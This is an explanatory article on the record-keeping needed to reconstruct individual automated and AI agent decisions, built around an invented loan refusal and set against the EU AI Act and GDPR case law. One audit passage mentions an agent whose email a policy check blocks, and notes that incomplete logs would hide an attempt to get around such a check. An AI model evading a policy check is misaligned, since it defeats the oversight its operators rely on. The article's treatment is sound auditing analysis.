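# Data Models for Reconstructing Individual Automated Decisions After the Fact

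## What it means to reconstruct an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a particular case that software makes or largely determines, whether or not a human confirms it. Banks use such decisions to refuse credit, employers to screen applicants, trading firms to place orders and tax offices to choose which returns to audit. Few are disputed, but when one is, a court, a regulator or the organisation itself has to reconstruct it. Reconstructing a decision means establishing from records what happened in that case, on what inputs, under which rules and by whose authority.

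*Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an announcement by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), describes a 492,000 euro fine against a finance company. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing, and when they asked for reasons, the company told them too little to meet its legal duties. The announcement does not explain why the company fell short. The company may have lacked the records, or it may have had them and explained them badly.

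### A refused loan

In an invented case, an applicant asks a lender for 12,000 euros on 3 March 2028. The lender gives the request to an agent, a system in which a language model chooses a series of steps, such as searches and calls to other software, to reach an outcome. The agent reads the application and retrieves version 7 of the lending policy, which caps monthly debt payments at 40% of monthly income. It gets a score of 612 from a credit bureau and a monthly income of 2,150 euros from an income-checking service. Debt payments come to 925 euros a month, which is 43.0% of income, and the agent recommends refusal. A loan officer confirms the recommendation.

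A week later a correction raises the income to 2,400 euros. A month later policy version 8 lifts the cap to 45%. The applicant complains on 10 November 2028, and by then the lender's database looks like this:

| | Used on 3 March | On file on 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2,150 euros | 2,400 euros |
| Monthly debt payments | 925 euros | 925 euros |
| Payments as a share of income | 43.0% | 38.5% |
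| Policy version and cap | version 7, 40% | version 8, 45% |
| Result | over the cap | within the cap |

An ordinary business database stores only the current value of each field, and each update overwrites the previous value. An employee who opens the file in November therefore sees an applicant who is well within the limit but was refused for no apparent reason.

To reconstruct the refusal, the employee needs both the income and the cap as they stood on 3 March, plus some proof that the agent used them. Only that pair produces a refusal. The old income passes under the new cap (43.0% against 45%), and the new income passes under either cap (38.5% against 40% or 45%). Giving the application to the agent again would not help, because the agent would fetch November's policy and income.

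### From published rules to records of single cases

Sending the applicant a copy of policy version 7 and a description of how the lender's agent works would not be enough to answer the complaint. Even if both were accurate, they would apply to every applicant, and the complaint is about one decision.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article, started from this gap: however much an authority discloses about a rule, people can still wonder whether it used that rule in their own case. The article's remedy is a property called procedural regularity, with four conditions:

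- The same policy governs every decision.
- The authority settles the policy, and reliably records it, before it knows whom the policy will affect.
- Each decision is reproducible from the policy and the inputs.
- No interested party controls any random input.

A 40% cap easily meets the reproducibility condition because anyone with a calculator can check it. An agent's decision is harder to reproduce, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the live sources an agent reads can change. Kroll and colleagues noted the second problem in simpler programs, which may behave differently from one run to the next if they depend on a fast-changing database. Capturing the program's whole environment for a later analyst would solve that problem, but they called it "unwieldy". They also pointed out that ordinary logs are just files, which somebody can rewrite to show events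 that never took place.

Researchers then looked beyond the rule to the data. Provenance is a record of what went into a piece of data or a decision, which activity produced it and who was responsible. Scientists had long used it to make research reproducible. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed using it to expose "decision pipelines", the chains of inputs that lead to a decision and the effects that follow from it. They worried mainly that visibility usually ends where data pass from one system or organisation to another.

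The loan has two such borders, one with the bureau and one with the income service. The lender holds the numbers they sent, 612 and 2,150, while they hold any records of how those numbers were produced. With good records, the lender can prove that it received an income figure of 2,150 euros, but it can't show how the service came to send a wrong figure.

Singh and colleagues also describe two ways to capture such records. Programmers can write recording into the application itself, but this misses whatever they did not foresee. Alternatively, the underlying platform can log every flow of data, which misses less but produces enormous volumes of records. Singh and colleagues expected most systems to need both, plus some manual records, since no technical tool captures what an employee was thinking.

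In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) included the organisation around the software in what should be reviewed. They drew on English administrative law, where courts generally review whether a public body followed a proper process rather than the merits of the outcome. They wanted records from every stage (commissioning a system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards) so that a reviewer could examine single decisions as well as the whole process.

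Their most useful requirement for a single case is that records capture what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. The lender's manual may require an officer to check each refusal, but it can't show whether the officer on 3 March saw the 43.0% or only a button marked "confirm".

Cobbe and colleagues asked organisations to record information that is relevant to the likely reviewer, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, rather than record everything. Indiscriminate records overwhelm the reviewer, are expensive to store and expose people's private information. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because the lender has to choose what to record in March and learns only in November what the applicant wants to know.

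### Four questions in one complaint

The applicant might want to know what happened, whether the lender followed the rules then in force, why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, or what would have changed the outcome. Answering each question generally requires more of the record than answering the one before.

To establish what happened, an inquirer needs the steps in order, with their times and the values they returned. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log with an entry for a database call but neither the query nor the data it returned, so nobody can recover the action from the entry. "Income service called, success" would have the same problem if it omitted the returned value, 2,150.

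Abandoned steps matter too. In another example, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent sends a modified version after a human approves it. If the record contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell a run in which nothing was blocked from an attempt to get around the check.

Two runs can also produce the same output through different decisions. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares two purchasing runs that both end in approval. In one, the agent reads a current warning about the supplier, gets an answer from the budget system and passes its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the other, the warning is out of date, the budget call times out and the approval comes from an informal override. The scheme therefore stores the recommendation and the act that gives it effect separately, each with its own links. For the loan, that means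 one entry for the agent's recommendation and another for the officer's confirmation, with the source of the officer's authority attached.

Whether the lender followed its rules is a harder question, because the inquirer also needs the rules. A check against the record can come out as compliance, violation or undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that if the record format omits a field the rule depends on, the answer is undecidable however many events the log holds. They concede that the result isn't deep, but it is the most practical point in the paper. For example, a lender whose log has no field for the policy version can't show that 43.0% was over the limit.

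The right version of a rule may not apply to the case. Pang and colleagues distinguish a valid rule from an applicable one, since a purchasing rule can be current but cover only orders below a certain sum. Someone also has to check that version 7 governed loans of 12,000 euros to this kind of applicant.

The refusal followed the lender's policy given the income figure it had on 3 March, but not given the corrected figure. To distinguish these two findings, a record needs two times for each fact, one for when it applied at its source and one for when it reached the lender. Pang and colleagues store both. Which time matters depends on the forum. Cobbe and colleagues note that English administrative law forbids public decision-makers to rely on factually wrong information, so showing that the policy was followed would not be enough there. Cobbe and colleagues don't propose to hold private lenders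 to that standard.

To explain the refusal, the inquirer needs to know how the inputs combined. If the cap was a hard rule, the arithmetic explains the outcome. But the agent also had the score of 612, and a list of inputs and outputs can't show whether it counted against the applicant, because the weighing happened inside the language model. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, accepts this limit for his own record format. With neural networks, ordinary logging can't capture the alternatives considered or the rules applied, so the record covers what the model had authority to do and leaves out its reasoning.

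How much this matters is disputed. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* that a layperson gains little from learning which data point influenced a model's output, and that the useful reasons often lie in events before and after the model ran. They want explanations that refer to the specific data of one decision rather than generic ones given in advance. One of their test scenarios, developed with a credit rating agency, resembles the loan, in which a bank refuses a credit card after obtaining a credit report. Such an explanation would be enough for an applicant refused on a hard cap, but it would be incomplete, and possibly misleading, if the model also weighed the score.

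If only the cap counts, simple arithmetic shows what would have changed the outcome. An income of 2,312.50 euros would have brought the ratio down to 40%, and so would debt payments of 860 euros. For a fixed formula, the rule and the inputs are therefore the only records needed, and the last three questions require much the same evidence.

For an agent, restoring a past decision and testing a different input require separate operations, which people often confuse. Replay rebuilds the past state from recorded events, using the recorded model outputs instead of calling the model again. Re-execution calls the model again on the recorded inputs to see what it produces. Replay can restore the state on 3 March exactly, but it can't show what the agent would have done with an income figure it never received. Testing that requires re-executing the decision with one input changed, using the same model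 version, instructions and settings, along with the responses of every outside service.

Pang and colleagues built a system for such experiments and tested what happens when part of this is missing. In one test, a tool timed out in 40 cases without leaving a trace in the graph of recorded steps, and a detector that used only the graph classified all 40 as harmless. In another, the correct verdict in 90 cases was that the evidence was inconclusive. The detector identified none of these from the graph alone, 60 when it also had the recorded conditions of the re-run, and all 90 when it had verification results too. The researchers planted these faults themselves, so the numbers do not measure how often such gaps occur in real companies.

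The ordering applies to records but not to understanding. For example, re-running the decision with 2,400 euros might change a refusal to an approval without making the reason any clearer.

### Four ways of keeping the record

Pressure to keep such records is growing. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, and European law already requires some logging and explanation. The laws don't supply a data format, however, so engineers have mostly adapted tools they had for other purposes. There are four main approaches:

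- A provenance graph links each item of data to the step that produced it and the party responsible, usually in the PROV format of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Huynh and colleagues use to generate explanations and Singh and colleagues suggest as a common language between organisations.
- An event log is an ordered list of things that happened, to which a system adds entries and never changes them; it appeals most to software architects who practise event sourcing, a design in which the log is the primary record and the program computes the current state from it.
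- Lineage is a record of which datasets, code and model versions each processing run read and produced, and data engineers and machine-learning teams favour it, with tools such as OpenLineage and MLflow.
- A decision record is a single structured entry that gathers what is needed to account for one decision, which is Solozobov's preference, while the engineers who keep systems running tend to rely on its near relative the trace, the linked and timed record of the operations (called spans) that one request set off.

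A lender could run all four at once, and large ones probably run two or three already without thinking of them as evidence. Solozobov surveyed more than 25 existing formats and concluded that none covers model outputs, rule checks, links between systems and human oversight together. He set the survey's criteria and designed the only format that meets them, so the result is weak evidence that a lender needs a new format. Fragmentation is still plausible, because in the loan case the score, the policy version and the officer's click could easily sit in three systems, with nothing to connect them to the same refusal.

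## What the EU AI Act requires to be recorded

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its main safety and documentation duties apply to high-risk AI systems. These are either products and safety components that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, or systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The lender's agent falls under Annex III because it assesses whether a person is creditworthy.

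The provider of a system develops it, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority. If the lender bought its agent from a software company, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. If the lender built the agent itself, it is both. A lender can also become a provider by buying a general office assistant and setting it to judge loan applications. The original vendor must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

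### Logs

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. This is a rule about design, so it falls mainly on the provider. The logs must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose, and they must cover events relevant to three things:

- spotting situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which a change to it amounts to a substantial modification (one that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose);
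- post-market monitoring, which is the provider's tracking of how the system performs once customers use it;
- the deployer's own monitoring of the system in operation.

Article 12(3) also sets minimum contents for logs, but only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match passing faces against a watchlist. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database checked, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The rule doesn't cover credit, but a rough equivalent for the loan would be the time of the run, the policy version and outside sources the agent consulted, the figures of 2,150 and 925 euros, and the name of the loan officer. That would be most of what the applicant needs.

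*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), a draft paper on tracing which step of an agent's run caused its decision, concludes that the Act prescribes minimum log content for only one Annex III class, remote biometric identification.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, to the extent that the logs are under their control. In the loan case, six months from the refusal ends on 3 September 2028, and the complaint arrives on 10 November. Under these two articles alone, the lender could have deleted the log two months before the complaint, although financial institutions keep such logs under their own sector's rules, which may require longer. When an agent's run passes through several companies' services, each company has to keep only the logs it controls, so none may be required to keep the full record.

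### Documentation, access and investigations

Providers must also draw up the technical documentation specified in Annex IV (Article 11) and keep it for ten years (Article 18). Mahale identifies the part of Annex IV that comes closest to covering an agent's internal workings, a description of "how software components build on or feed into each other". For the loan agent, this description would show that an income service supplies a figure and that the agent reads a lending policy. Because the provider writes it before the system goes on sale, the description would be the same for an applicant the lender accepted as for one it rejected.

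Authorities can obtain existing logs, but they cannot recover data that was never logged, such as an income figure. Under Article 21(2), a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs under the provider's control if the authority makes a reasoned request. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If an agent's maker also developed the underlying language model, the Commission's AI Office can order the maker to retain any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance, with an exception for some systems that financial institutions provide.

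Article 73(6) requires a provider to investigate a serious incident after reporting it. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A single mistaken refusal would probably not count as a serious incident, though a pattern of discriminatory refusals might. Mahale writes that this provision is the closest the Act comes to requiring an inquiry into what caused an output, but that it doesn't specify any record for investigators to use.

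Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the applicant a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system in Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers that such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

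### The postponement and the disputed start of Article 86

All of this was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and in force since 27 July, postponed part of it. The stated reason was that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and most of the duties above, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Articles 73 and 86 are in Chapter IX, which still applies from 2 August 2026.

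| Duty | Who owes it | Date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Giving authorities access to logs (Article 21(2)) | provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Investigating serious incidents (Article 73(6)) | provider | 2 August 2026, disputable |
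| Explaining individual decisions (Article 86) | deployer | 2 August 2026, disputable |

Mahale reads the last two dates as written. On that reading, people refused credit by an agent have had a right to an explanation since August 2026, but for the first sixteen months no one has a duty under the Act to keep the logs that could support one. He objects that nobody can check how far the explanations fall short, because the Act doesn't yet require the records. He doesn't claim that Article 86 requires anyone to trace a decision to a particular component.

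The text also supports a different reading, on which the right exists but binds nobody until December 2027. Article 86 applies to a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Annex III shows whether credit scoring is listed, but Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. Until Article 6 applies, it is hard to tell which listed systems count as high-risk.

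Article 111(2) is a bigger problem for Mahale's reading. As amended, it applies "this Regulation" to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new date only if those systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. Any agent that refuses a loan in late 2026 is in service before that date. Because the wording covers the whole Regulation, Articles 86 and 73(6) also seem not to apply to such an agent unless its design changes significantly.

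In Mahale's favour, the lawmakers listed exactly what they were postponing and left Chapter IX off the list. Their recital on the exemption (an explanatory passage without binding force) also covers selling and certifying systems, which are the provider's concerns, and never mentions the rights of affected people. It would be odd to leave a right in force for sixteen months when nobody could use it. But the binding text of Article 111(2) is broad, and the second reading fits it better.

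The exemption could also cover the loan in the example, even though the refusal on 3 March 2028 comes three months after the new date. According to the recital, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. If the software company first sold this agent in October 2027 and hasn't significantly changed its design, the lender could buy a copy in January 2028 and still be exempt. Replacing the language model inside the agent might well count as a significant change, but replacing policy version 7 with version 8 probably would not, since the policy is a document the agent reads.

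### The standards that should fill in the detail

Companies usually work out what an EU product law requires them to build by following harmonised standards rather than from the law's text alone. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. One could reasonably expect these standards to specify the missing log content.

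The Commission requested the AI Act standards in M/613, a decision of June 2025 that replaced an earlier one based on the proposal for the Act. Mahale found that its entry on logging consists of two sentences, which call for specifications on record-keeping that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12". The request uses the same formula for other subjects. The Act leaves the detail to the standard, but the request refers the drafters back to the Act and gives them no further instruction about what a log should contain.

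*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how two linked draft standards divide the work. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, adapts it to the AI Act.

#### ISO/IEC 24970

The international draft covers logging for AI systems in general. National bodies voted on a version of it between November 2025 and February 2026, and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* reproduces part of that version. That version has chapters on designing a logging system, what should trigger an entry, what information to log, and storage and access. The triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes, drift in the model's behaviour, and human interventions. An informative, non-binding annex offers a sample data structure.

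According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, logs must record error details (codes, messages, severity), how the system handled the errors (retries, fallbacks, escalation), and context such as timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The draft imposes no fixed schema.

This would help an engineer more than a refused applicant. On 3 March the income service promptly returned a wrong number and the loan agent used it, but nothing in the agent failed. The request and the refusal would each trigger an entry, but VDE's list does not clearly require the provider to store the value 2,150 or the policy version. A conscientious provider might store both anyway, and the final text may be stricter than the draft VDE summarised.

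The drafters concede in their introduction that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and that what matters can change later.

#### prEN 18229-1

Mahale wrote that drafts at this stage are not public, but a standards catalogue shows the opening pages of *prEN 18229-1*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), including the table of contents and definitions. The draft sets requirements for identifying, storing and protecting events. It groups the events to log by the purposes in Article 12: risk, substantial modification, post-market monitoring and monitoring by the deployer. Remote biometric identification has its own chapter, as in the Act.

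The draft's definition of an "event" includes an expected change that does not happen, so in the loan example, a call to the income service that never returned could count as one. The provider's duties also depend on the kind of harm the system might do. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it, which could be much longer than six months. Harm here includes interference with fundamental rights, even of an economic kind. A refused loan looks reversible because the lender can reconsider, but the harm might be irreversible if the applicant lost a flat in the meantime.

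#### Where the drafts stand

Neither draft appears to be a finished European standard yet. In June 2026 Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage and prEN 18229-1 the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. That enquiry ran until 20 August 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists prEN 18229-1 as under development.

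According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard after publication and cites it in the Official Journal only if it reflects the law accurately. Mahale searched in September 2026 and found no harmonised standards cited under the AI Act, so for now nobody seems able to rely on the presumption of conformity. The catalogue entries give forecast publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970, which would leave about half a year for the Commission's review before the logging duty starts.

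The schedule may also limit further improvements to the text. CEN and its electrical engineering counterpart, CENELEC, announced a temporary shortcut for AI standards (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). After a positive enquiry, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next edition. If they do this for prEN 18229-1, companies will have to work with a text close to the one circulated in May 2026. The Commission must still issue guidelines on Article 12 and, by 2 September 2027, guidance on post-market monitoring plans. Either could add the detail that the standards lack.

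### Does Article 12 cover individual decisions?

There is a respectable argument that the AI Act requires companies to be able to reconstruct every decision, as people who sell logging tools and some who write about them say. Article 12 ties traceability to the system's intended purpose, and a credit agent's purpose is to decide individual cases. The logs must help to identify risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which belong to individual people. It would be hard to comply with Articles 73(6) and 86 without records of individual cases, and lawyers normally try to read a law so that its parts work together. The European draft also uses the word "reconstruct" in its definition of traceability.

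But the full definition of traceability that CEN's drafters give for Article 12 is the ability to reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning for an authority or provider to verify that it conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition doesn't provide for reconstruction for the applicant, or for the deployer, who would have to answer the complaint. It also doesn't cover verifying whether 43.0% was the right figure to hold against this applicant.

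Mahale reaches the same conclusion from the Act itself by examining the three purposes in Article 12(2). The provision on risk concerns whether a system as a whole presents a risk. The provision on post-market monitoring covers the system's performance over its lifetime and, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems, but not its internal components. He argues that a provider could satisfy all of this and still be unable to say which retrieval or tool call determined a contested decision.

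Suppose the loan agent's provider keeps such a log, recording the time, software version, outcome and any errors for each run, along with daily refusal rates and average scores. The provider could use it to show that the approved version was running, that the lender used it for loans, and that its behaviour hadn't drifted. It could also compare refusal rates between groups of applicants, if it had the data. But nobody could learn from the log that the agent used an income of 2,150 euros or a cap of 40%. By Nian and colleagues' result, whether the lender followed its policy would then be undecidable.

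Article 12(3) is strong evidence that Article 12 does not require records sufficient to reconstruct individual credit decisions. It requires logs of the inputs and the names of the people involved, but only for biometric identification systems. If the general duty already covered these details for every system, there would have been little reason to list them for that one class. For credit systems, Article 12 requires logs that will often contain some of the evidence needed for reconstruction. The provider chooses the level of detail and has to justify it by reference to the system's purpose and risks. Mahale adds that the Act doesn't stop anyone from recording more.

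### The refused loan under the Act

If the software company first sold the agent in January 2028, no exemption applies, and the lender owes the applicant an explanation under Article 86. The lender can easily describe the AI system's role, since an agent recommended refusal and a loan officer confirmed it. The main elements of the decision are the 43.0% ratio and the 40% cap. The lender's database no longer shows either, and neither the six-month rule nor Article 12 guarantees that a log still does.

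How much more the lender must explain depends on what "the main elements of the decision taken" means. Mahale takes the phrase to cover the substance of the human decision but not how the system arrived at its output. On that reading, the lender need not say whether the credit score of 612 counted against the applicant. This reading works if the officer weighed the case. If the officer only pressed "confirm", the human decision had no substance apart from the agent's recommendation, and the lender probably could not describe its main elements without describing what the agent relied on. The record of what the officer saw therefore affects how much the lender has to explain, and no rule in the Act clearly requires that record for a loan.

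The Act also splits the duties awkwardly, because the lender has to give the explanation but the software company designed the log. To be able to answer complaints, the lender has to negotiate for the missing fields when it buys the agent, and then set its own retention period. The software company must have a written agreement with the suppliers of tools and services it builds into the agent, and since the 2026 amendments it can be fined for not having one. But that agreement only has to cover what the company needs to comply with the Act. If the Act doesn't require a credit agent's log to contain the income figure, it is unlikely to require the income service to document how it got the figure wrong.

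Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. For a refused loan, the obvious law to check is the GDPR.

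## What GDPR explanation rights require a controller to show

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, puts its duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. The lender is the controller for the refused loan, and the credit bureau is the controller for the score it calculates.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR use the same phrase to require a controller to disclose that it uses automated decision-making and, "at least in those cases", to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller must also explain the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks what the controller holds.

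"Those cases" are the ones in Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

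None of these articles mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Only recital 71, which is not binding, does.

### The dispute over individual decisions

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision. In the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) writes that, in their view, a controller must provide only general information about how its algorithm works, which it could give before making any decision.

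The GDPR's wording supports the view that controllers do not have to explain individual decisions. A controller sends the Article 13 notice when it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 repeats the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to future effects. Lawmakers who wanted a right to have single decisions explained could have moved it from Recital 71 into an article.

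Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that the phrase has to be interpreted functionally, so information is meaningful if the person can use it to exercise their rights, including the right to contest the decision. If the lender tells the applicant only that it compares debts with income, she can't know whether to dispute the income, the debts or the cap.

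### Who made the decision

Someone has to establish which party made the decision and whether a human took a real part in it before asking what an explanation must contain.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with the first point in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal the factors or their weights. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

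The CJEU held that a credit agency makes an Article 22 decision when it calculates a score, if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also reasoned that counting only the bank's action as a decision would leave a gap, because the agency would owe no explanation and the bank would generally lack the information to give the one it owed.

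The bureau in the loan example may therefore have to explain the score of 612, but only if the lender draws strongly on its scores. If the 40% cap decides most refusals, the lender probably doesn't. The bureau can't tell from its own files how heavily the lender relies on the scores, so the lender's records of how its agent uses them help to settle which company has to answer.

The loan officer's confirmation raises a similar problem inside the lender. Metikoš cites guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators, which say that human involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

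The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard on 4 April 2023, when it gave three rulings on requests from ride-hailing drivers at Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that a risk team in Krakow had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of that ruling, Uber did not show that this work was much more than a symbolic act. The court identified no case in which the team had spoken to a driver after the first block and then based its decision on that conversation. The trade news site TaxiPoint reported that Uber had also left the reviewers' qualifications unclear.

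In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for unlawful automated decision-making. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, traces the case to a collective complaint filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that no human took part when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Articles 22 and 13 as the legal basis.

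Uber disputes part of this, saying it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the company plans to appeal and that the investigation covered 2018 to 2022. In 2026 the parties still disagree about whether a person took part in decisions made four to eight years earlier. Good records of who reviewed each account, when, and what they looked at would do much to resolve this.

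The lender should expect to carry the same burden as Uber. If its only evidence of human involvement is a click on "confirm", a court could well find that the agent made the decision alone.

If the officer did weigh the case, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. The Amsterdam court limited the right to Article 22 decisions, but in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading, since the GDPR's phrase "at least in those cases" can be read to allow for other cases. The CJEU has interpreted the phrase only for Article 22 decisions, so the question remains unsettled. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require full automation, so it could cover an applicant whom the GDPR leaves out.

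### The procedure "actually applied"

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the main authority on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. D&B had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

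D&B then provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that D&B owed her at least:

- the personal data it had processed to build each factor, such as date of birth and address;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
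- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. She had good reason to check it, because the information D&B had given her, including a score, indicated very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

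The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. Even when the processing is complex, the controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which data the mechanism used.

The CJEU's position is close to that of Selbst and Powles. Much like them, the court reasoned that people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't properly contest it. The phrase "actually applied" makes sense only for something that has already happened, so the argument from the forward-looking wording of the notices no longer works for Article 15.

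But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough as an explanation, and that a controller does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. It suggested that for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

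It also separated two rights that the Vienna court had treated as one. The ordinary right of access lets people check whether their data are correct, while the explanation right covers what the controller did with the data. CK could use the first right to obtain the profile that D&B had actually sent to the phone company. The second right required D&B to explain why that profile differed from the result it had given her.

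A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data has to give the protected information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The Amsterdam court had reached similar results two years earlier. It ordered Uber to give the deactivated drivers the personal data behind the deactivations, in a form that let them check whether the processing was accurate and lawful. In the Ola case, Metikoš reports, it required information complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. It rejected both companies' trade secret defences because withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied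 and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### What the controller needs to have kept

The GDPR doesn't mention a decision log, and the CJEU didn't require D&B to keep one. A controller could reasonably argue that it doesn't need one because it owes the person a general account of the logic and a copy of their data, but no information about the individual run.

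Several parts of the rulings support this view. The phrase "procedure and principles" sounds general. The CJEU did not want a description of every step, and it left the accuracy of the data to the ordinary right of access. In the Uber case about matching and pricing rides, the Amsterdam court asked for the weight of each factor only "at an aggregated level". A lender that took this view could keep a short description of its method and its normal customer database. It would also hold less personal data, in line with the GDPR's data minimisation principle.

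Suppose the lender answers the applicant on 10 November by explaining that its agent compares monthly debt payments with income and applies a cap of 45%. It encloses her data, which show an income of 2,400 euros and payments of 925 euros. Every statement is true on the day the lender writes it, and together they imply that she qualified for the loan. CK received a similar answer, which showed good credit standing despite a refusal, and the CJEU required D&B to explain the discrepancy.

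The general account is therefore adequate only if both the account and the data are the ones from 3 March. A controller that kept no record of inputs, versions or thresholds can describe its current procedure, or the one it thinks it had, but it cannot know whether it applied that procedure.

A lender that uses a fixed formula would not need a separate log entry for each decision if it kept a dated archive of its policies and a full history of each customer's data.

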